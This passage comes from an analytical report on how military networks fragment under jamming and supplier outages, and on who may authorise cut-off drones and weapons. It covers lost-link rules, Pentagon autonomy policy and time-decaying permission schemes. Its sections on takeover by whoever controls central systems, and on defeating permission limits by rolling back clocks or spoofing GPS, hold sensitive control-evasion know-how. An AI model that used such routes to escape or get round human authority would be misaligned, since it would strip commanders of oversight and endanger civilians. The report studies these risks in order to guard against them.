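An ordinary mesh needs a complete route at the moment of sending, but in store-and-forward networking, also called delay-tolerant networking, each node stores a message until it connects to another node that can take it closer to its destination. That node does the same, so the message may cross the battlefield even if the sender and recipient never have a complete route between them.

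A drone could carry data this way between two islands 20 km apart. At 100 km/h, the flight takes 12 minutes. At 50 megabits per second, a one-gigabyte file takes just under three minutes to load and the same to unload, so delivery takes about 17 minutes in total. That would be fast enough for maps and software but far too slow for controlling a missile.

The network also needs a rule for how many copies of each message to make. Passing a single copy from node to node saves storage and airtime, but the message is lost if an enemy destroys the vehicle carrying it. Giving every node a copy makes delivery more likely but fills the network with duplicates. Messages also need an expiry time, because an hour after a target is reported, something else may be at that location. An island without a live connection to headquarters may therefore still receive delayed messages from it, including orders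 from whoever controls headquarters by then.

### What the Army's tests have measured

The US Army has only recently begun to test its new networks under serious interference. At the Project Convergence exercise in spring 2024, it moved large amounts of data between services and allies, but Joseph Welch of Army Futures Command told Albon that the network had been "essentially pristine". That summer, the Army's NetModX experiments in New Jersey tested how about 100 technologies performed among hills and trees.

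Ivy Mass, in May 2026, was much tougher. Eleven cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers attacked a prototype of the Army's NGC2 network while a division manoeuvred. The largest jammer, the trailer-mounted MAMBA-E, imitated an enemy system known from intelligence. Domestic rules prohibit jamming satellite navigation, so other devices imitated the effects of such jamming. According to Breaking Defense, command posts that stayed out of contact with the enemy could still communicate with units farther back.

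This is encouraging, but it isn't a test of mesh radio alone, since NGC2 also uses satellites and mobile-phone technology. The Army simulated the loss of those links too, using its RNEE system, which fits into a vehicle's cabling and interferes with its traffic without transmitting anything. Reports of soldiers overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. The increase is better evidence of how little interference soldiers faced in earlier exercises than of how well the network performed. Neither the Army nor Breaking Defense gives the number of radios involved or the share of messages that arrived, so the result can't be compared with the threshold of 4.5 neighbours.

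Feeney (2026), in *'Radio Rodeo' leverages C5ISR Center expertise, facilities to improve NGC2 tech*, reports that in a separate trial in March and April 2026, Army engineers tested vehicle radios from more than half a dozen companies, first against simulated interference in a laboratory and then on crowded frequencies in the field. Each company received a detailed report on its own radio, but the Army's public account contains no scores.

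Node counts come mainly from manufacturers. The radio company TrellisWare advertises more than 50 megabits per second and networks of over 800 nodes, after demonstrations for NGC2. If 800 radios shared 50 megabits per second equally and only one could transmit at a time, each would average about 62 kilobits per second, enough for speech and short messages but too little for good video. The 800 figure is the network size the equipment supports, not the number of radios that stayed connected under jamming.

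### Mesh radios on attack drones in Ukraine

Russia has run the largest wartime trial of mesh radio on drones. Its Geran drones, based on the Iranian Shahed, originally flew to fixed coordinates. *Networking the Shahed*, from the defence newsletter luftlage, reports that in 2025 Russia put Chinese mesh modems and cameras first on the Gerbera, a cheap decoy, and by mid-year on the Geran-2. Operators could then see through the drone's camera and steer it towards moving targets. In December 2025 such drones struck a ship near Odesa, about 70 km from Russian-held territory, and reportedly a moving train about 80 km from Belarus.

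In February 2026, Russian forces lost access to the Starlink satellite terminals they had been using. *China's drone modem pipeline* (Zayakin and Ryan X, 2026) describes the replacement, in which drones near the border connect to repeaters in Russia or Belarus and relay signals to drones deeper inside Ukraine. *Дрони стають мережею* ("Drones are becoming a network"; Herts, 2026) puts the range of precise remote control at roughly 150 to 175 km, and dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km* reports that it was about half that a year earlier. The modems cost $2,000 to $12,000 each, compared with a little over $400 for a cheap Starlink terminal.

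A strike on a Kyiv business centre in September 2026 shows how a short relay chain can work inside a defended city. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on defence technology, one jet-powered drone hit the building while another circled at an altitude of nearly three kilometres, relaying the control signal and filming the attack (Moroziuk, 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'*). From that height, the radio horizon over flat ground is about 225 km away, well beyond the Belarusian border. Beskrestnov has also suggested that Russia may have hidden repeaters in the city (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv*), although his account of this strike doesn't require any.

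The control link worked despite Kyiv's electronic defences, and Herts reports that Ukraine can't yet jam these networks reliably. Jamming is difficult partly because the drones use different frequencies. The modems on the small Molniya drone operate at 1,300 to 1,500 MHz, according to UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones*, and the Molniya also sends an analogue video signal to lure jammers. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* gives 1,600 to 1,800 MHz for another drone, whose modem the Russians can swap for a different one. The footage is a biased sample, however, because Russia has more reason to release videos of hits than videos that end when the link fails.

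Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types* repeats a claim that the network can keep relaying after losing 80% of its drones. By the threshold for randomly scattered nodes, that would require more than 22 neighbours per drone before the losses. A dense swarm over a city might have that many, but a thin chain stretching 150 km from the border would not.

The same article describes Russian operators controlling Molniyas through a Gerbera. The two drones' modems came from the same manufacturer and used the same band, but a licensing restriction had previously kept them from connecting. Beskrestnov's answer was to shoot down the Gerbera, after which the Molniyas would "fall on their own". So far, these networks seem more vulnerable to losing a relay than to having a link jammed, but Ukraine can exploit this only if it finds the right drone and reaches it in time.

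## How far networks have held up in war and in exercises

The war in Ukraine provides the longest public record of what happens when a modern army loses its communications links. Malware, jamming, enemy fire and faults at an American company have all cut them, for periods ranging from hours to months.

### Ukraine's modems, shells and drones

The Viasat hack of February 2022 took weeks to repair because many of the modems it disabled had to be replaced. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The company reported that month that the attackers had entered the part of the network that manages the modems and sent genuine maintenance commands, which overwrote data in the modems' memory. Smith and Atwell had suspected a corrupted software update, but either way the attack used a central channel that the modems trusted. The hack also cut the remote monitoring of about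 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The turbines kept running under their own controls, but engineers took nearly two months to restore contact with most of them.

The effect on Ukraine's army was probably smaller than early accounts suggested. In March 2022 Viktor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "really huge loss in communications". But that September he said the army had mainly used land lines and kept the satellite service as a backup.

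Russian jamming did more lasting damage to weapons that steer by satellite. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that corrects its flight using GPS. Dan Patt, Clark's co-author at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in March 2024 that the shells hit their targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% of the time after six weeks. At the lower rate, a battery needs about 17 shells for each hit instead of one or two. Those hit rates are from 2023, and in May 2024 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had stopped firing the shells. Excalibur's failure shows how well Russia can jam satellite navigation, but it isn't evidence of a fragmented network, because it didn't cut any unit off from headquarters.

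Estimates of drone losses also go out of date quickly. In May 2023, Watling and his RUSI colleague Nick Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, but the numbers have grown enormously since then. Steckler writes that Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed systems a year, mostly small attack drones that a pilot steers by video and doesn't expect to get back.

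The share of drones that reach their targets is now a better measure than the number lost. In February 2025, Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front. A CSIS report from the following month, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share that did from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. Gunfire, weather and pilot error also bring drones down, so none of these figures measures jamming alone. But heavy losses pushed both armies towards drones that finish an attack on their own or trail a fibre-optic cable.

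Ukraine also loses more than 3,000 handheld radios and 300 Starlink terminals a month, according to Capt. Josiah Turner, an American signal officer who had served with the group assisting Ukraine, in DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission* (2026). His colleague 1st Lt. R. Forrest Ansell Jr. warned that an antenna, a cable on the ground or the heat of a generator can draw fire within minutes. Ukrainian soldiers have become good at repairing equipment near the front, and local firms make covers that hide the terminals' heat. An army that replaces these losses can stay connected as a whole even if a platoon somewhere loses contact every day.

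### When the supplier cuts the link

On the evening of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX, which runs the service, blamed internal software that operates its core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said Starlink was down along the entire front. Some units continued their missions without the live video that commanders normally watch. Russian jammers had disrupted Starlink in places, including near Kharkiv in May 2024, but not along the whole front at once.

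Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had ordered Starlink service cut over parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals lost their connection, and troops lost the drone video they were using to watch Russian forces. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that an attempt to surround a Russian position at Beryslav then stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

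In February 2026 Russian forces lost access to Starlink. They had been using smuggled terminals at the front and had begun fitting them to drones. SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals, and all others stopped working in Ukraine. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser who tracks Russian drones, said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many places. He had reason to exaggerate, but he also admitted that some Ukrainian units lost service because they had not registered their terminals in time. The news agency AFP calculated from Institute for the Study of War maps that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. The shutdown probably helped, although nobody can say how much ground Ukraine would have gained without it. Russian drone crews turned to Chinese mesh modems.

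A supplier can cut a network far more selectively than a jammer. Radio noise affects every vulnerable receiver within reach, and may affect the jammer's own side. The February list worked terminal by terminal, so Ukrainian and Russian soldiers a few kilometres apart could use similar dishes and the same satellites, but only the Ukrainians would get a connection. Anyone who gained control of such a list could cut off the units most likely to resist and keep the rest connected.

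### The air campaign against Iran

American forces ran an integrated network on a much larger scale in the air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said they used Maven for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense. That is about 340 a day. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the command in charge of the campaign, gave a total of more than 11,000 targets by 28 March, so the pace was fastest in the first month.

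The kind of target matters more than the total number. A crew can load a building's coordinates before take-off and attack it without any link. But if a missile launcher appears during the flight, someone has to find it, choose a weapon and reach the crew before the launcher moves. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged in real time and that rapid command systems let forces deal with them immediately, LatestLY reported. By his account, the network handled more than a hundred such targets a day on average.

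This workload was well below what officials say the software can process. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, as saying that image-recognition software had increased targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000. Adding Claude to Maven raised the figure to 5,000. The campaign's average was about 7% of that. Staff could have lost their links for an occasional hour and made up the work later with little effect on the total, so the number of targets is weak evidence of how often the links failed.

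Iran interfered with satellite navigation. Wired's *Attacks on GPS Spike Amid US and Israeli War on Iran* (2026) reported that the maritime intelligence firm Windward had found more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf region with missing or false data from GPS or from the radio system that broadcasts their positions. Some ships appeared inland on maps. The Week's *How GPS jamming is playing havoc in the Middle East* attributes the interference to every side, with Iran especially active in spoofing, or sending false signals. Merchant ships also use civilian receivers, which are easier to fool than military ones, so the shipping data can't show whether Iran disrupted the satellites and data links that carried American orders.

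Iran also attacked communications sites on the ground. The Space Review used satellite images to examine strikes on bases in the Gulf, including Camp Arifjan and Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. It judged that attacks on such sites could have a greater effect than the physical damage suggests, but said it was unclear how much the strikes had harmed the American network. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

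Iran's own network may have failed. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. space and cyber forces lead early phase of Operation Epic Fury*, Caine said that American space and cyber forces were the "first movers", disrupting Iran's ability to "see, communicate, and respond" before the main strikes. The United States therefore fought with working links against an opponent whose links it had already attacked. This supports the view that a large force can use an integrated network in a real war, but it is weak evidence about a war with China, which could strike more of the satellites and bases that American networks depend on.

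### Jamming brigades in the Mojave Desert

In exercises at the National Training Center in California, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy against visiting brigades, with equipment ranging from backpack jammers to copies of powerful Russian systems. Its officers told Breaking Defense (*‘California jammin’*, 2026) that they can't completely shut down a brigade's communications. Battalion headquarters are getting a satellite link that is especially hard to jam, and smaller units can switch to backups. American units plan four ways to communicate: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency (PACE).

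The backups keep units in contact but carry much less information. Soldiers who had a digital map with everyone's position may be left with voice radio or short text messages. Commanders take longer to decide, and parts of the brigade attack at different times, so the regiment can defeat them one by one. Jamming can therefore cause a brigade to lose a battle even if its units all stay in contact.

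The regiment has the same digital maps but copes better when they fail. Its commander, Col. Kevin Black, has his soldiers constantly send information over several networks, and junior commanders at the front decide when to change systems. He said that losing one network doesn't slow them down. This suggests that a unit with good links can keep the habit of acting alone, at least if it practises constantly. The regiment fights eight to ten simulated battles a year on ground it knows well, and it would be impractical to train every combat brigade that much.

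The first trials of NGC2 were less demanding. According to GAO, the Army's evaluators found its links "resilient and effective" in a test in January and February 2026, but acknowledged that the test had not stressed them to their full capacity. In later tests, they planned to look more closely at how the data layer and the cloud work together when simulated links are poor.

The Ivy Mass exercise in May added real jammers. Brasher, the opposing commander, varied the jamming at random to put the 4th Infantry Division's units out of sync. He told Breaking Defense that a complete shutdown would have been less useful to him, because a brigade that is sure it has lost its links will work around the loss. The Army is developing software to distinguish outages caused by jamming from those caused by faults.

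The network's designers also expect vehicles to lose contact with the cloud. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes hub vehicles that carry their own computers to keep applications running locally, with other vehicles connecting to them as spokes. The main hub at Ivy Mass was the division commander's armoured vehicle. An island of cut-off vehicles can keep its maps and targeting software if it has a working hub, but without one it may have little more than radios. The hubs are therefore obvious targets, as gateways are in a mesh network.

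### The July 2026 capstone

The largest test of NGC2 was Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at the same training centre from 20 to 29 July 2026. Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026) put the number of soldiers at 9,700, compared with about 4,000 in a normal rotation there. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment again played the enemy, and a 5,000-foot peak and rocky ridges blocked radio paths.

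Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told Axios that seeing his own soldiers and the enemy on the shared map had allowed the division to fire and move faster (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). Soldiers also valued the live location tracking, but they told DefenseScoop that equipment lost its connection fairly often and that some applications didn't show all the data they needed.

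Heat caused one of the clearest failures. In temperatures above 100°F (38°C), some Starlink terminals overheated and carried less data. The Army had banned the manufacturers' staff from the training area, so soldiers improvised by soaking T-shirts in iced water and laying them over the antennas, according to Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026). The fix was cheap and it worked, but supply trucks may not have ice to spare in a war. Terminals of the same model share this weakness, so a heatwave can affect all of them across a desert, including those outside a jammer's range.

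How much jamming the division faced is less clear. The regiment regularly uses real jammers against visiting brigades, so it very probably used them in July too. But the Army's announcements and the press reports don't list which links the regiment attacked or for how long.

The test was also partly simulated, with computers generating messages from imaginary neighbouring divisions to load the network with realistic traffic. Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, reports that the simulation team was still developing its ability to model complex losses of connectivity. The team's leader hoped to have a fuller model of jamming and other non-physical attacks by the next experiment. The capstone therefore thoroughly tested whether NGC2 could handle a division's traffic in harsh conditions, but it is less certain evidence of whether an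 enemy could cut the network.

### The decision to field it

The Army called the exercise a success and decided to extend NGC2 to more units. Ellis described it as "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, said the service would drop any part that had not performed as advertised, but officials did not say which parts it would drop.

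In September, III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the computers and communications equipment, two of the four layers, but not yet the shared data layer or the applications, Lawrence reported. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, was due to receive all four, starting with software in October. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Matthew McFarlane, said on 13 October that finishing by the end of fiscal 2027 would depend on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

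Cost could slow the programme more than jamming does. GAO found that equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs over $1 billion. At that price, equipping eleven divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting corps headquarters, though lighter divisions should cost less. The Army had no estimate of the network's lifetime cost and no schedule showing which units would get it in which year. American forces will therefore use a mixture of old and new systems for several years, and some networks that are separate now will stay separate during that time.

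McFarlane also declared the traditional PACE plan dead in Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026), because soldiers work through its four communication methods in order, by hand, while an enemy can jam several frequency bands at once. If soldiers need ten minutes to notice each failure and switch systems, and a jammer has already blocked the first three methods, they lose half an hour before reaching the fourth. McFarlane would instead have software split up each message, encrypt the pieces and send them over several kinds of link at the same time.

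This would shorten the gaps but could make units easier to find. McFarlane warned that any emission makes the sender a target, and a unit that uses four transmitters gives the enemy four signals to look for. He proposes using low-power radios and hiding military messages in ordinary commercial traffic. That may work in a city in the Philippines but not on an empty island where the Army's signals are the only ones.

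### Which breaks spread and which ones lasted

Jammers have caused most of the small breaks in these cases, but the widest ones came from software.

| Case | Cause | Who lost service | How long it lasted | How people coped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | Hackers disabled modems | Users in Ukraine and across Europe | Weeks, for those who needed new modems | Land lines, then Starlink |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Fault in the supplier's software | Ukrainian units along the whole front | About 2.5 hours | Flew some missions without live video |
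| Starlink, February 2026 | Supplier blocked unapproved terminals | Russian units in Ukraine | Indefinite for blocked terminals | Other radios and mesh modems |
| Exercises in California | Real jamming | Parts of visiting brigades | No public figures | Slower backup radios |
| Capstone, July 2026 | Heat, terrain and perhaps jamming | Some soldiers of one division | No public figures | Cooled the antennas by hand |

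The record supports the idea that jamming breaks up networks mainly near the front, while networks in the rear hold together. Front-line drone pilots lose links every day, but the headquarters that directed strikes on Iran kept working through the campaign. Distance from the enemy does not protect against a fault at the supplier, however. The Starlink outage of July 2025 cut off users far from the fighting at the same time as soldiers in the trenches.

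How quickly a network recovers also depends on the cause. A jammed radio can work again as soon as the jammer stops, and SpaceX fixed its software within hours. A disabled modem has to be replaced, which took weeks in 2022. Russian units with blocked terminals could not restore the service and had to build an alternative. Two of the three wartime outages in the table were not resolved within days.

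These cases are a biased sample. Ukraine and Russia don't publish logs of when each unit lost its last route to headquarters, and a platoon that lost contact and then died in an attack may leave no record of it. Officials are also quicker to announce the enemy's outages than their own. No country has yet fought a war against an opponent able to jam radios, destroy satellites, hack ground stations and bomb headquarters on the scale that China might.

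Even so, the network breaks that reached across a whole front in Ukraine came through a central system that thousands of terminals depended on, not through the enemy jamming that is usually expected to break up a force. That changes the argument about takeovers, because a usurper who controlled such a system would not have to fear that kind of break and could decide which units it affected.

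## Who may decide when a unit or a weapon is cut off

A force that has lost contact with headquarters can leave decisions to the people on the spot or to its machines. The term "edge autonomy" covers both, since a platoon with its own computers and a drone can each keep operating alone. But armies delegate to people and machines in different ways.

### What commanders leave to their subordinates

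The problem is about as old as military radio. During the First Battle of the Marne in 1914, the German commander, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, couldn't radio instructions to forces that had advanced beyond his telegraph lines, because a transmitter on the Eiffel Tower disrupted his signals from 150 miles away. The US Air Force officer Dave Lyle recounts the episode in *Some Fundamental Concepts of C2 in Contested Environments* and argues that the basic difficulty remains.

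Under mission command, an order begins with the commander's intent, meaning the purpose of the task and the situation it should bring about. A commander might order a lieutenant to hold a bridge until noon so that refugees can escape, and forbid her to cross the river or shell the town. If the enemy starts crossing somewhere else, she can leave the bridge and block the new crossing, because the purpose was to protect the refugees. The US doctrine that McGiffin quotes stresses "trust, force of will, initiative, judgment, and creativity". The commander and the lieutenant have to trust each other, since a lieutenant who expects punishment for every departure from the plan will stay at the bridge.

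Some permissions take effect only when contact fails. A general might allow a brigade commander to send in the reserve after six hours without contact. The US Air Force calls these conditions-based authorities. Their advantage is that headquarters knows roughly what a silent unit is allowed to do, even if it can't see what the unit is doing. But headquarters and the unit need to agree on what counts as lost contact, or an officer who wants more freedom could stop answering the radio.

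A unit that is cut off needs the means to act as well as permission to decide. Lyle separates authority, which a commander can delegate in advance, from control, which depends on what the subordinate can see, reach and direct. An army battalion usually carries its own supplies and can fight alone for a while. A group of stealth aircraft may need tankers, jamming aircraft and intelligence from several distant bases, so its leader could have full authority and still be unable to carry out the mission. Mission command developed in armies, and Lyle's argument suggests it does not transfer fully even to human air crews.

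He also doubts that a cut-off unit should always try to keep the initiative, since it is sometimes better to pause. If headquarters has gone silent and several bases are damaged, repeating yesterday's list of air missions could wear out the force for nothing.

China's armed forces are traditionally more centralised. A commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a Communist Party committee within the unit makes major decisions collectively. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Such officers would be poorly suited to mission command. A ship with a commander and a commissar aboard can still make decisions when cut off, but the two have to agree. This slows decisions and makes it harder for one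 rogue officer to misuse the ship. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how its isolated units would behave. Its leaders may also find it easier to trust software approved in Beijing than junior officers they don't know.

### What a drone does when it stops hearing its operator

Engineers call the loss of contact with an uncrewed machine a lost link, and they have to choose in advance what the machine will do when that happens.

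| Lost-link rule | Reason to choose it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Saves the machine | The route home may lead the enemy to the launch site |
| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover | The machine uses up fuel and may be within range of enemy fire |
| Abort | Ends the attack at once | The force loses the weapon, and the enemy may recover it |
| Finish the assigned task | Jamming does not save the target | The target or the people around it may have changed |
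| Choose a new target | The weapon stays useful if the first target has gone | It may choose wrongly, with nobody able to correct it |

Designers can combine these rules. A reconnaissance drone might loiter for two minutes, climb to look for a signal and then go home. A cheap attack drone may not have enough battery to return, so it can only crash or attack something.

Finishing an assigned task seems the safer way to continue an attack because a person chose the target, but that person's information keeps getting older. In Metrick's missile example, targets moved every 20 minutes on average. If a target is equally likely to leave at any moment, there is a 39% chance that it will have left within ten minutes of the link failing. A building won't move, but people may have taken shelter in it since the operator last looked.

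An enemy can also exploit the rule that drones follow when they lose contact. If they return to base, a jammer can send them home. If they choose new targets, the enemy can use jamming to pick where and when they do so unsupervised, perhaps near a village or an allied base. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) raised a related danger, warning that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians so that the host country would restrict American access to its bases and airspace.

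Several people may share the choice of lost-link rule. A manufacturer supplies the options, officials approve the design, and a commander or operator may pick the setting for a mission. Daniels recommends clarifying who holds authority over a military AI system throughout its life.

### The American rule on lost communications

Directive 3000.09 is the U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Its first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), contained a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon must not select and attack any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could therefore finish attacking a tank its operator had chosen, but could not select and attack another.

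The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version and dropped the sentence about lost communications, but its definitions preserve much of that sentence's effect. The glossary, included in AGORA's plain-text copy of the directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that can hunt for any tank of a given model after losing its link is therefore an autonomous weapon, even if it never does so while the link works.

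An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive therefore allows drones that pick new targets when cut off, provided they pass this review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and a war with heavy jamming would be an obvious time to ask for a waiver.

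Weapons must also complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further instructions from its operator. A cut-off weapon can't get instructions, so it must stop when it reaches either limit. Until then it may continue, because the rule doesn't require a weapon to stop just because it has lost contact.

Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area was new. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and he reads the change as ruling out weapons unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the new version loosens another rule. The old directive waived senior review for some defensive weapons supervised by people on the same ship or base, who could walk over and switch off a faulty one. The new version extends the exemption to weapons that defend a site from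 elsewhere, and to some that defend uncrewed vehicles. If the link to one of these weapons fails, its supervisors may be unable to stop it, because nobody is near enough to shut it down by hand.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive no longer puts "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person. So when a lead drone picks targets for the rest of its swarm, no operator has selected those targets, and the swarm needs review as an autonomous weapon however short and reliable its internal links are.

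The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires an annual review, the directive's first fixed revision cycle. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim of these reviews is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That aim is ambiguous under jamming, because a weapon can respect the chain of command by following its last valid order or by doing nothing until it receives a new one.

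Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, and the 2023 text applies until a new version replaces it. Gallego feared that the short deadline and the memorandum's stated aim of removing barriers to rapid deployment would weaken testing and human judgment. A yearly review could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them, but a limit on weapons that are cut off might last only until the next revision. Congress could make such a limit more durable by putting it into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate panel has approved its own rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, though this is an early step.

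### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements for a possible international instrument and report to the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The group's drafts would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest, for example by limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an attack. Those limits would apply with or without a working link, so they suit cut-off weapons better than a general requirement for human supervision.

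The talks run by consensus, so any participating government can block a text, and a new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions on such matters don't bind governments. In December 2024, 166 countries voted there for further consultations, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

Checking compliance would be hard. An inspector can count missiles, but two identical drones may follow different rules when they lose contact, and an army could change those rules with a software update the night before an attack. States might agree more easily on narrow promises. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) proposes building a wider accord on that understanding, although he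 writes that the Trump administration has rolled the understanding back.

### Whether a machine can follow intent

Mission command works for a machine only if the machine can do something similar to what the lieutenant did at the bridge. Her commander told her why the bridge mattered, but a simple autonomous weapon would receive only a specification, such as to attack tracked vehicles within 500 metres of the bridge until noon. If the refugees arrive on tracked farm tractors, or the enemy crews climb out to surrender, the specification still permits an attack. The lieutenant would hold her fire even though nobody had mentioned tractors. If the enemy crosses two kilometres upstream, the weapon stays at the bridge and the refugees lose their protection.

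People also misunderstand one another's intent. Getto retells the Charge of the Light Brigade in 1854, when Lord Raglan, watching from a ridge, ordered the British cavalry to stop the enemy carrying away some guns. The officers in the valley could see only a different, heavily defended Russian battery. About 670 men charged it, and 278 were killed or wounded within 20 minutes. Getto uses the story as a warning about military AI, but because everyone involved was human, it is better evidence that intent is hard to convey between two places with different views of the battle. Islands have the same problem.

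Human subordinates do have one advantage in such cases. They can use knowledge that nobody put into their orders. Getto's other example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system reported an American nuclear launch. He discounted the warning partly because he knew the system was new and untested. A program following a specification would have discounted it only if someone had anticipated that doubt and written it into the specification.

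A more capable AI could narrow the gap. A language model can read a paragraph about refugees and infer that their tractors are not targets, which older weapons software could not do. But the commander then has to trust its judgment in situations no test covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind *Hands on the Trigger*, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or Germany. A commander learns how far to trust a lieutenant by working with her for months, and can ask her to explain the plan in her own words. A model's good answers are weaker evidence, because it may explain an order correctly and still misread the camera image it uses for its next decision.

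Machines are probably better than people at keeping to limits that engineers can state precisely. As long as its software and sensors work, a drone won't cross a boundary out of anger or stay past a deadline for revenge. Some tasks also need very little understanding of intent. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act and few harmless objects it could mistake for its target. The case for delegating to a machine is therefore fairly good for a narrow task in a simple setting. It is much weaker for holding a bridge among refugees, the kind of task for which armies developed mission command.

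### Permissions that shrink with time

Several proposals would let a machine act alone only within limits that someone sets beforehand. The simplest is a time limit, which also restricts distance. A drone flying at 150 km/h can travel 50 km in the 20 minutes after it loses contact, so it could end up anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. If it has to stop after five minutes, the circle shrinks to about 490. The area grows with the square of the time, so short limits are especially valuable.

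A geographic limit is more precise than a time limit, but it depends on accurate position data. The jammer that cuts the drone's link may also send it false satellite signals. The drone could then cross into a city while its software still placed it over the battlefield, and the limit would not stop it. A clock inside the drone is harder to tamper with from a distance, so designers would do well to use both limits.

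Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, proposes reducing a machine's permissions in steps, which the paper calls authority decay. If t is the time since the machine last verified its authority with headquarters, then its permissions A(t) are

- full, if t is less than 24 hours
- reduced, from 24 to 48 hours
- minimal, from 48 to 72 hours
- essential functions only, after 72 hours

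While the machine is out of contact, its permissions can only narrow, because each set falls within the previous one. Before the mission, officials responsible for command, law and safety each sign a digital package that defines the limits. A separate hardened component checks every action against the package and blocks any that exceed those limits, whatever the AI recommends. When contact returns, the machine uploads a record of its decisions and receives new authority.

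The design's weak point is the clock, because an enemy who captures the machine and turns the clock back might recover permissions that had expired. A dead battery could also do this by resetting the clock to 1970, so Campbell requires the machine to give up all autonomous operation if its clock shows a time before the mission began. The design also needs tamper-resistant hardware, which the cheapest drones may not have. Campbell has not built the system, and the estimated delay of about 15 milliseconds per decision comes from calculations based on comparable equipment.

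The thresholds in the paper suit ground sensors and patrol craft. An attack drone that flies for 40 minutes would keep full authority until it crashed, so its authority would have to be reduced after minutes rather than days. Campbell allows planners to change the thresholds. In the paper's example of a surveillance swarm, the drones may navigate and classify what they see but may not attack on their own at any stage. Campbell also concedes that a package may not fully capture the commander's intent and that rules of engagement need human interpretation.

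Shrinking permissions would make a takeover harder in one way, because machines that lost contact with a usurper would gradually stop acting on the usurper's instructions. The three signatures would help too, unless the usurper held all three keys. But a usurper who controlled renewals at headquarters could renew permissions for obedient units and let everyone else's shrink, much as SpaceX used a list of approved terminals to cut off one army and not the other. An enemy could also disarm a force's machines by jamming the force for long enough.

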